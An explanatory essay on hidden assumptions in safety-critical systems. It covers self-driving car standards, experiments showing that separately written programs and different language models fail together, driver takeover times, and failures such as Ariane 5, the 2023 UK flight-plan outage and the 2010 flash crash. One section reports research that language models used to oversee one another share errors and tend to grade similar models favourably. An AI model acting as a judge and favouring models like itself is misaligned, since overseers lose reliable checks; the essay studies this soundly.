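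The principle means that no list of assumptions can be complete, but we can't tell from it how dangerous an incomplete list is. Most of the missing assumptions are harmless to leave out, such as the assumption that road users do not fly. Others are worth adding. For example, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* ends its long list of conditions by asking whether any are missing, and a reader suggested opportunities for malicious attack.

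For a century, engineers could assume that a car had a human driver. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, they rate a hazard partly by whether a driver could keep control. When the possible injuries are the most severe and the situation is common, a fault gets the strictest rating, D, if many drivers could not handle it, but a B, two levels lower, if nearly every driver could. A supplier may have built a part to a lower standard because it expected someone to be at the wheel.

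Koopman and Fratrik point out that wherever a safety standard gives credit for a driver's response to faults, the automation takes over that duty. Koopman (2024) lists other duties the driver no longer performs, including handling surprises, keeping the vehicle within its operating limits and interpreting rules sensibly. These duties are easy to miss because removing the driver does not change a part's design, code or test results, so the supplier's change records may contain nothing that would prompt anyone to rate the hazard again.

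Machine learning adds assumptions that few people would think to write down. Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, so it effectively depended on pedestrians not wearing any. Its developers had apparently not trained it on rainy days or near construction sites, where people wear yellow.

Ryan and McDermid (2024) write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that people describe a system's surroundings in terms of weather, road layouts and types of road user, while a trained model works with arrays of numbers and may divide the same surroundings quite differently. They give the example of an object detector that mistook street art on a building for a bus. They argue that testing by human categories alone leads to false confidence, and that engineers should examine the model to find out where it works. This is a position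 paper rather than an experiment, and they are unsure how feasible their proposal is. Other researchers have tried to measure how much of a neural network's internal activity a set of tests covers, but according to *M³-Test*, later work found that raising this coverage does not necessarily reveal more defects.

Records of normal operation cannot reveal an assumption that always holds, but an experiment can, as a test with a second robot would have done at the hospital. Testers do not always have to identify the assumption in advance. Koopman describes a tool that altered the messages on a vehicle's internal network, mixing normal values with exceptional ones, while a monitor checked whether the vehicle broke its safety rules. Robustness tests of this kind found software that could not handle time running backwards, and a robot whose joint spun dangerously when it received an angle of infinity.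 However, such a tool can vary only what a message can express, and the hospital robots received no message about whether the machine opposite would move. To look further, engineers use hazard analysis, a family of structured methods for asking what could go wrong.

### Assumptions that stop being true

Even a complete list can go out of date. Before the second firm's robots arrived at the hospital, an engineer could have written down the condition behind the waiting rule and confirmed it by watching the door. The condition later became false even though the first firm had changed nothing, so requiring that firm to retest after every change it made would not have helped.

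A single fleet can have the same effect as it grows. Two robots form only one pair, but 20 robots form 190, so a kind of meeting that the designers reasonably ignored may happen daily.

Growth also increases exposure to events that were always possible. If each car drives as far as before, a fleet that grows from 100 cars to 10,000 will encounter a given event a hundred times as often. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, gives this as one reason to doubt that carmakers can make learned systems safe simply by testing them more. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar problem in business software. Components that have worked for months fail when usage jumps, sometimes because a new customer's account contains an odd combination of values.

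This kind of exposure reveals old weaknesses, which a longer test might have found. The second firm's robots were a different case, because no test of the hospital as it was then could have contradicted the assumption.

Growth can also make a small error rate matter more. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, an interview with Yoshida, Koopman considers a city where all the traffic lights go out. If 98% of vehicles handle this correctly, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 still do not. Computer drivers, unlike human ones, also do not make their mistakes independently.

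People often know about a change beforehand. The hospital knew it was buying more robots, and if the first firm had told it what the waiting rule depended on, someone could have checked. Change is therefore a stronger argument against a list that designers write once than against one that people keep up to date. But to keep a list up to date, the people who make a change must know which assumptions it affects, and the second firm had no reason to read the first firm's documents.

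### How far ISO 21448 answers the arguments

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise when a road vehicle has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation. It divides scenarios into four groups, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, rather than requiring developers to list every assumption. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting how the vehicle is used, and they look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. They may release the vehicle once they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

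Koopman similarly writes that safety has always meant catching enough unusual cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not catching all of them. He thinks robotaxis are at least a decade away from that point, if they can reach it at all.

This approach largely answers the argument from combinations. If failures usually depend on a few conditions, developers can run a few thousand tests, rather than examine 95 trillion situations, and find most of the failures that involve the listed attributes.

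Even if developers do not need to see every rare event, they still have to show that the remaining risk is small, and the rule of three applies to that too. If the acceptable rate is one serious event in 100 million miles, they need about 300 million miles without one, or another kind of evidence. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the alternative of monitoring vehicles closely and responding to each near miss before a similar case causes a loss. They warn that anyone who relies on this must consider whether several unusual cases could occur together.

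The standard helps least with assumptions that have always held. A developer who finds no new hazardous scenarios may have found them all or may have tested under conditions that never varied. Deliberate experiments can uncover particular assumptions, but they do not show how many remain unknown.

Change is easier to deal with, because ISO 21448 also requires developers to monitor vehicles after release and respond to new hazards. If an assumption that no longer holds first causes trouble for a few vehicles, the operator can correct the rest in time. But monitoring does not work when the assumption fails for the whole fleet at once, because there is no earlier, smaller incident to learn from.

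## Controlled experiments: systems that fail together and people asked to take over

When an assumption fails for a whole fleet, spare units of the same design fail too. Engineers commonly use two other kinds of backup, a second system that other people built separately and a person who takes over. The second system is a good backup only if it fails independently of the first, and the person only if they respond in time. Researchers have tested both assumptions in controlled experiments.

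### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. The extra versions help much less if they tend to fail on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. The question was practical because Airbus already used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. The researchers had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor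 against a missile.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Given how often each program failed by itself, independence predicts only about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson measured the difference with the statistic

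z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, n is the number of inputs and P is the probability of a joint failure if the programs are independent. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The experiment gave 100.51.

The students' shared surroundings do not explain the result. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in Irvine, on the other side of the country, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at those rates, they would have been unlikely to share even one failure.

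Some of the students had separately made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which they do. The 200 acceptance tests revealed none of these shared assumptions.

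### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a model that explains how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version chosen at random, from all those that programmers might write, fails on input x. An input that most people find difficult has a high θ. If someone chooses two versions independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

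P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure expected under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. A variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence, and equally common only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose θ is 0.5 for the hardest 1% of inputs and 0.0001 for the rest. A single version then fails on 0.51% of inputs. If versions failed independently, two would fail together on 0.0026% of inputs (0.0051²). In the model, they fail together on 0.25% (0.01 × 0.5²), about 96 times as often. When one version fails, the other has a 49% chance of failing on the same input.

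A vote among three versions hardly helps in this example, failing on 0.50% of all inputs compared with 0.51% for one version. On the hard inputs, each version is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the majority. If θ were above 0.5 on those inputs, the majority would be wrong there more often than a single version. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under which several versions are a better choice than one.

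Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that teams develop by different methods. With methods A and B, the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than if their failures were independent. For example, fog makes it hard for a camera to detect a car ahead but has much less effect on radar. A second team using the same camera would not provide this advantage, even if it worked completely separately from the first.

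### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment, arguing that its student programmers had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams had produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

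Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They objected that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. They could find no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They pointed out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ than their own six-page specification did.

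Much of this dispute was about which group had worked more carefully, and readers cannot settle that from one side's reply. A later NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, is better evidence. The researchers, who included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities. They also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

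Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. According to their reply, a single program in their experiment failed on average 700 times in a million inputs, while a group of three failed 40 times, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. Three independent programs with that average rate would have failed only about 1.5 times in a million (3 × 0.0007²). Adding the extra programs would therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than a designer who assumed independence would have expected.

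Testing can't easily correct that expectation when a system must be extremely reliable. American aviation rules in effect allow a critical airliner system one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at that level of reliability. By the rule of three, showing that joint failures are rare enough would take about three billion hours without one.

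### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

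Voting helped again. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each on average, which is more than the average single program. The benefit depended on which three programs were in the group, and every program had passed the acceptance tests.

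Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had found no such ambiguity behind their students' common faults, so the same document may have caused different problems for people and language models.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. According to the summary in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining models made programs more reliable, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

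None of these experiments could detect a condition missing from the specification, because a program that follows an incomplete specification counts as correct. If the hospital had ordered three versions of its robot's software from the same specification, all three might have waited at the door, in which case a vote among them would not have revealed the problem.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

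Companies also use language models to check one another's work, on the assumption that models from different developers make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The one from Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

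On Hugging Face, pairs of models gave the same answer to 42% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where they knew it, design. A Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

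Random choice is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same ones more often than chance. But a shared error does the same harm, whatever its cause, when someone relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues showed one such harm in a simulated job market. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been independent.

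Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and each question has one right and nine wrong options. If the models were independent, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1% (0.3 × 0.3 / 9), so they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

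The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend.

Models also tended to give similar models better grades. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, but the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues caution that this correlation does not show that similarity causes favourable grades.

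### Newer models and larger groups

Pairwise comparisons, such as correlations, do not show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three systems face four equally common types of input. In the first case, all three systems fail on one type, and a different single system fails on each of the other three. In the second case, no system fails on one type, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In both cases, each system fails on half of all inputs and each pair fails together on a quarter, but all three systems fail together on a quarter of inputs in the first case and never in the second.

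*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model is wrong. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote, could get at most 94.8% of the problems right. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8%. An error in the answer key could also make it look as if every model had failed a problem, and Chen had to correct an automatic grader that misjudged wordy answers.

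For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how little a large group may add. If the errors of N estimates are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models that made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models in forecasting events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

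A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best of them scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

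Adding a model from a second company does not always reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a model with openly available weights was only 0.07. But the group with the most independent errors did not always have the most accurate majority vote, since a weaker model may make different errors but also more of them.

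In one exception, reported in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. These studies use different tasks and measures, so their correlations are not directly comparable. The studies do suggest that designers should measure independence on the task they care about instead of inferring it from suppliers' names. The models in these tests answered separately, unlike language models that work in groups and can pass mistakes to one another.

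### How long drivers take to respond

A person is a very different kind of backup from a second program, but has to notice the problem and act in time. In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. An alarm then sounds, perhaps because a crashed car is blocking the lane. Researchers measure the takeover time from the alarm (or from the event itself, if there is no alarm) until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

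Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Many studies tested several conditions, so the analysis included 520 average takeover times. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no need to hurry.

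The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is the best way to isolate the effect of one factor:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| An alert the driver can only see, instead of one they can hear or feel | +1.41 s |
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
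| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| No request to take over, instead of a request | +0.58 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |

The figures for visual alerts, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of available time shows that these experiments measure more than reaction speed. Drivers with more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests.

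Some studies found that drivers with little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A takeover recorded after one second does not necessarily mean that the driver understands the situation.

### Why the mean is the wrong figure

A designer who allowed exactly 2.72 seconds for a takeover would leave many drivers too little time. Takeover times are skewed because most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher.

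For illustration, suppose that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds. The median is then 2.42 seconds and σ, the standard deviation of the times' natural logarithms, is about 0.48, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median. The share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(t / 2.42) / 0.48), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

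| Time allowed | Drivers who respond too late |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 40% |
| 5 s | 7% |
| 7 s | 1.4% |
| 10 s | 0.16% |

Even at the rate in the last row, a fleet that made 100,000 takeover requests a day would get 160 late responses a day. Earlier reviews of takeover experiments had suggested that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and that 10 seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues say that their data cannot establish a safe time limit, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

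A smooth curve fitted to ordinary responses would not predict those cases, and a mean can hide them. If 99 drivers respond in two seconds and the hundredth is asleep and takes a minute, the mean is only 2.6 seconds. In some experiments, the reported means left out participants who did not respond at all, even though these participants most clearly contradicted the assumption that a driver will take over.

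The mean does provide some information about slow drivers. Its correlation with the standard deviation was 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver usually also widen the differences between drivers. If holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the mean, a designer should allow more than 1.33 extra seconds for slow drivers. The same problem arises wherever a design depends on how quickly a person responds, as with Boeing's assumption about pilots of the 737 MAX.

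### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show what slows drivers down, even if the times differ on the road. For example, holding a phone probably delays a driver in a real car too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

It is hard to tell whether people respond faster or slower in simulators than they would on the road. Participants may feel little danger and so be in less of a hurry. But 92 of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. They were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request to take over. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months has had no recent practice and has no reason to expect a request.

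Reports from real roads do not settle the question. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a research review, cites 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with average times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times are similar to the simulator results, but manufacturers usually employ trained test drivers to watch the road, whereas a Level 3 system permits the driver to look away.

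### Remote operators

A driverless car may get help from a person in a control room. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses expert interviews to describe the handover. The vehicle notifies an operator while it is manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition. The operator connects, assesses the situation, and takes over once the vehicle is in a safe state, usually at a standstill. The operator then either drives the vehicle remotely or gives it advice, and later returns control.

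The results of driver experiments do not transfer directly to remote staff, because a few seconds' delay matters less to a stationary car than to one approaching an obstacle. But each driver in those experiments was responsible for one car, while remote staff may serve many. Suppose ten operators each need two minutes to resolve a request. If 100 cars ask for help at the same moment, the last ten wait 18 minutes before anyone answers, even if every operator performs as expected. An experiment with one operator and one car would not reveal this delay.

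The paper notes that in the interviews, the experts may have left out steps that seemed self-evident to them, such as the vehicle sending the operator data about its situation. Sending that data requires a working network connection.

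## Accident investigations: five failures traced to unstated assumptions

Accident investigations can uncover assumptions that no experimenter thought to test, because investigators start with a failure and work back to the assumption behind it. In these five cases, people relied on assumptions about what data a system would receive, what other machines were doing, or how pilots would react. Usually, someone had considered the matter years earlier, but the people who later depended on the answer did not know about it.

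### Ariane 5: a value that had always fitted

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. It steered using an inertial reference unit, which works out a rocket's speed and orientation from gyroscope and accelerometer readings. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one ready to take over. Their design was almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

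The engineers assumed that horizontal bias, a value that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, would fit into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software calculated the value in a 64-bit format that can hold much larger numbers, then converted it. A value too large to convert would cause an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error.

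According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. But the code contained no justification for the decision, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find one among the project's many documents.

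The engineers were right about Ariane 4, which could not gain enough horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds to push the value past the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the reference unit, so the supplier had no instruction to test the unit on that trajectory.

The calculation no longer served any purpose when the error occurred. It belonged to a program that aligned the unit before lift-off. More than ten years earlier, engineers had set this program to keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that launch staff could restart an interrupted countdown without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. The staff used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its countdown was different, but the project kept it so that the rocket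 would have the same software as Ariane 4. The program caused the failure about ten seconds before it was due to stop.

The backup unit shut down first, about 37 seconds after ignition. The active unit shut down a twentieth of a second later, for the same reason. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air broke it apart.

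The backup was useless because the engineers had planned only for random hardware faults, not for a single cause that could disable both units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning this way, and pointed out that the rule had switched off two healthy units.

A ground test with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have revealed the error. The project had originally planned to include the real units in its full simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted the project's technical arguments but considered it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment for Ariane 5.

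The board made 14 recommendations. It told the project to switch off the alignment program after lift-off, to put trajectory data into specifications and tests, and never to let a sensor stop sending its best available estimate. It also asked engineers to identify "all implicit assumptions made by the code" about the values that equipment supplies, and to check them against the equipment's limits. Engineers can do this systematically because a program has a finite number of variables, each with a range. The search would not have revealed the assumption that only hardware fails, which the board addressed separately by asking the project to consider software failures when deciding which components were critical.

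### The UK air traffic control failure: one name for two places

On 28 August 2023, the computers that process flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working for about six hours. NATS (En Route) Plc (NERL) operates them, and Frequentis Comsoft supplied them. An independent panel published its findings on the failure in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

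A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. The software matched waypoints by name, which works only if a name refers to the same place throughout a plan. The aviation industry has long known that waypoint names can be duplicated, and more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation with another. NERL had specified that the system must handle duplicates, but the coding was more complex than expected, and the supplier's programmers left out the necessary logic. Neither company found the omission in testing.

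It did no harm for years because a failure required four conditions at once:

- The route had to include two waypoints with the same name, one before the aircraft entered UK airspace and one after it left.
- One of the two had to be close to the point where the aircraft left.
- The airline's original plan had to include the first of them but not the second.
- The original plan also had to omit the point where the aircraft left UK airspace.

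NERL told the panel that the system had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination.

A flight from Los Angeles to Paris met all four conditions. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, had added waypoints to the airline's plan, as it normally does. The UK software then looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, accepting only waypoints that were also in the original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which put the UK exit point long before the entry point on the route.

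The software detected that this route was impossible, and the primary system disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. This took about 20 seconds. The two systems were in separate rooms with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software.

Restarting them did not help, because a separate message system held each flight plan in a queue until it received confirmation that processing was complete. The faulty plan never produced that confirmation, so it stayed at the front of the queue and shut the processing system down again after every reconnection. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel observed that both systems were working as designed. The two hospital robots had also behaved correctly, according to their logs.

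Recovery depended on people, and the arrangements for reaching them were also weak. It was a public holiday, so the engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NERL's engineers knew each system well but knew less about the connection between them. The supplier understood that connection, but the engineers did not contact it until more than four hours after the failure began. The supplier estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

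Meanwhile, staff entered flight plans by hand. They could process about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour, so NERL had to restrict departures. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NERL defended letting one flight plan stop the whole system. The software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, so stopping and raising an alarm seemed safest. The panel argued that the system should have set the plan aside instead. The supplier conceded that, with hindsight, the designers should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary system.

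NERL's later tests strengthened the panel's argument. In June 2024, after the panel had finished its final report, NERL found that the original 2018 software would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the others. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate names, but it had a separate check for nonsensical results. The supplier left out this check when it largely rewrote the software in 2021, and NERL had not known that the check existed.

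The panel recommended that NERL review how it makes sure that software meets its requirements, and explain which of its systems have backups with different software and which do not. NERL's backups for radar and for radio communication with aircraft use different software, but NERL considered this too expensive for flight plans. It is uncertain whether different software would have helped, because a second team might have included the logic for duplicate names, which the specification mentioned, or might have found it just as hard to code and left it out too.

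The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, had not audited the 2021 changes because it thought they were unlikely to create significant safety risks. The panel recommended that it also consider how a failure would affect airspace capacity. A system that shuts down safely can still disrupt every airline that depends on it, much as a car that stops safely can still block a street.

### The 2010 market crash: trading volume as a sign of buyers

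On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, staff of the markets' two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traced the trigger to an automated selling program.

The program was selling E-minis, which are electronically traded futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. An investment firm, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is sensible if high volume means that many people want to buy. The program depended on that assumption, though the firm may never have thought of it in those terms.

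The assumption usually holds because volume tends to rise when more buyers and sellers arrive, but it fails when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the firm's contracts and quickly resold them. Each resale added to the volume without adding a lasting buyer. The program responded to the increase by sending more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

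A simplified model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other investors trade b contracts a minute, and intermediaries resell each of the program's contracts k times within the same minute. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, the total volume is b + (1 + k)s, so in the next minute it sells:

s′ = 0.09 × (b + (1 + k)s)

Let b be 10,000. If nobody resells anything, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. If intermediaries resell each contract five times, sales settle at about 1,960, even though there are no more real buyers. If they resell each contract more than about 10 times, sales grow every minute without limit. These figures are invented, and real traders would not behave so regularly, but the program's rule had nothing to stop this growth.

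The regulators' timeline shows events in the E-mini market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) includes much of it, and the figures for high-frequency traders come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the volume, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
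| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the fall |

By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In the 14 seconds before the pause, less than 1% of the high-frequency traders' trading added to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. They concluded, as quoted by the CFA Institute, that high volume is "not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (the ease of selling without driving the price down).

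Other traders bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

The same firm had sold as many contracts in a single day before. According to the CFTC and SEC, that earlier sale combined manual orders with several programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours. In May 2010 the firm relied on volume alone, on an afternoon when fears about European debt had already made buyers scarce.

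People still disagree about how much of the crash the sale explains. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed objected that its trades made up only about 1% of the day's volume, which the market could normally absorb easily. This defence is weak because it relies on volume, the same unreliable measure the program used. Traders interviewed for Euromoney's *Securities trading* pointed instead to an unidentified seller of 3,000 contracts. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, maintained that her staff had enough information to determine the cause. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and mentioned the nervous market as well as the sale.

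Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade over four days. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could react. Their agreement with the regulators is not independent confirmation, because the regulators' account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of their paper. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and placing false orders. The regulators had not identified him in 2010.

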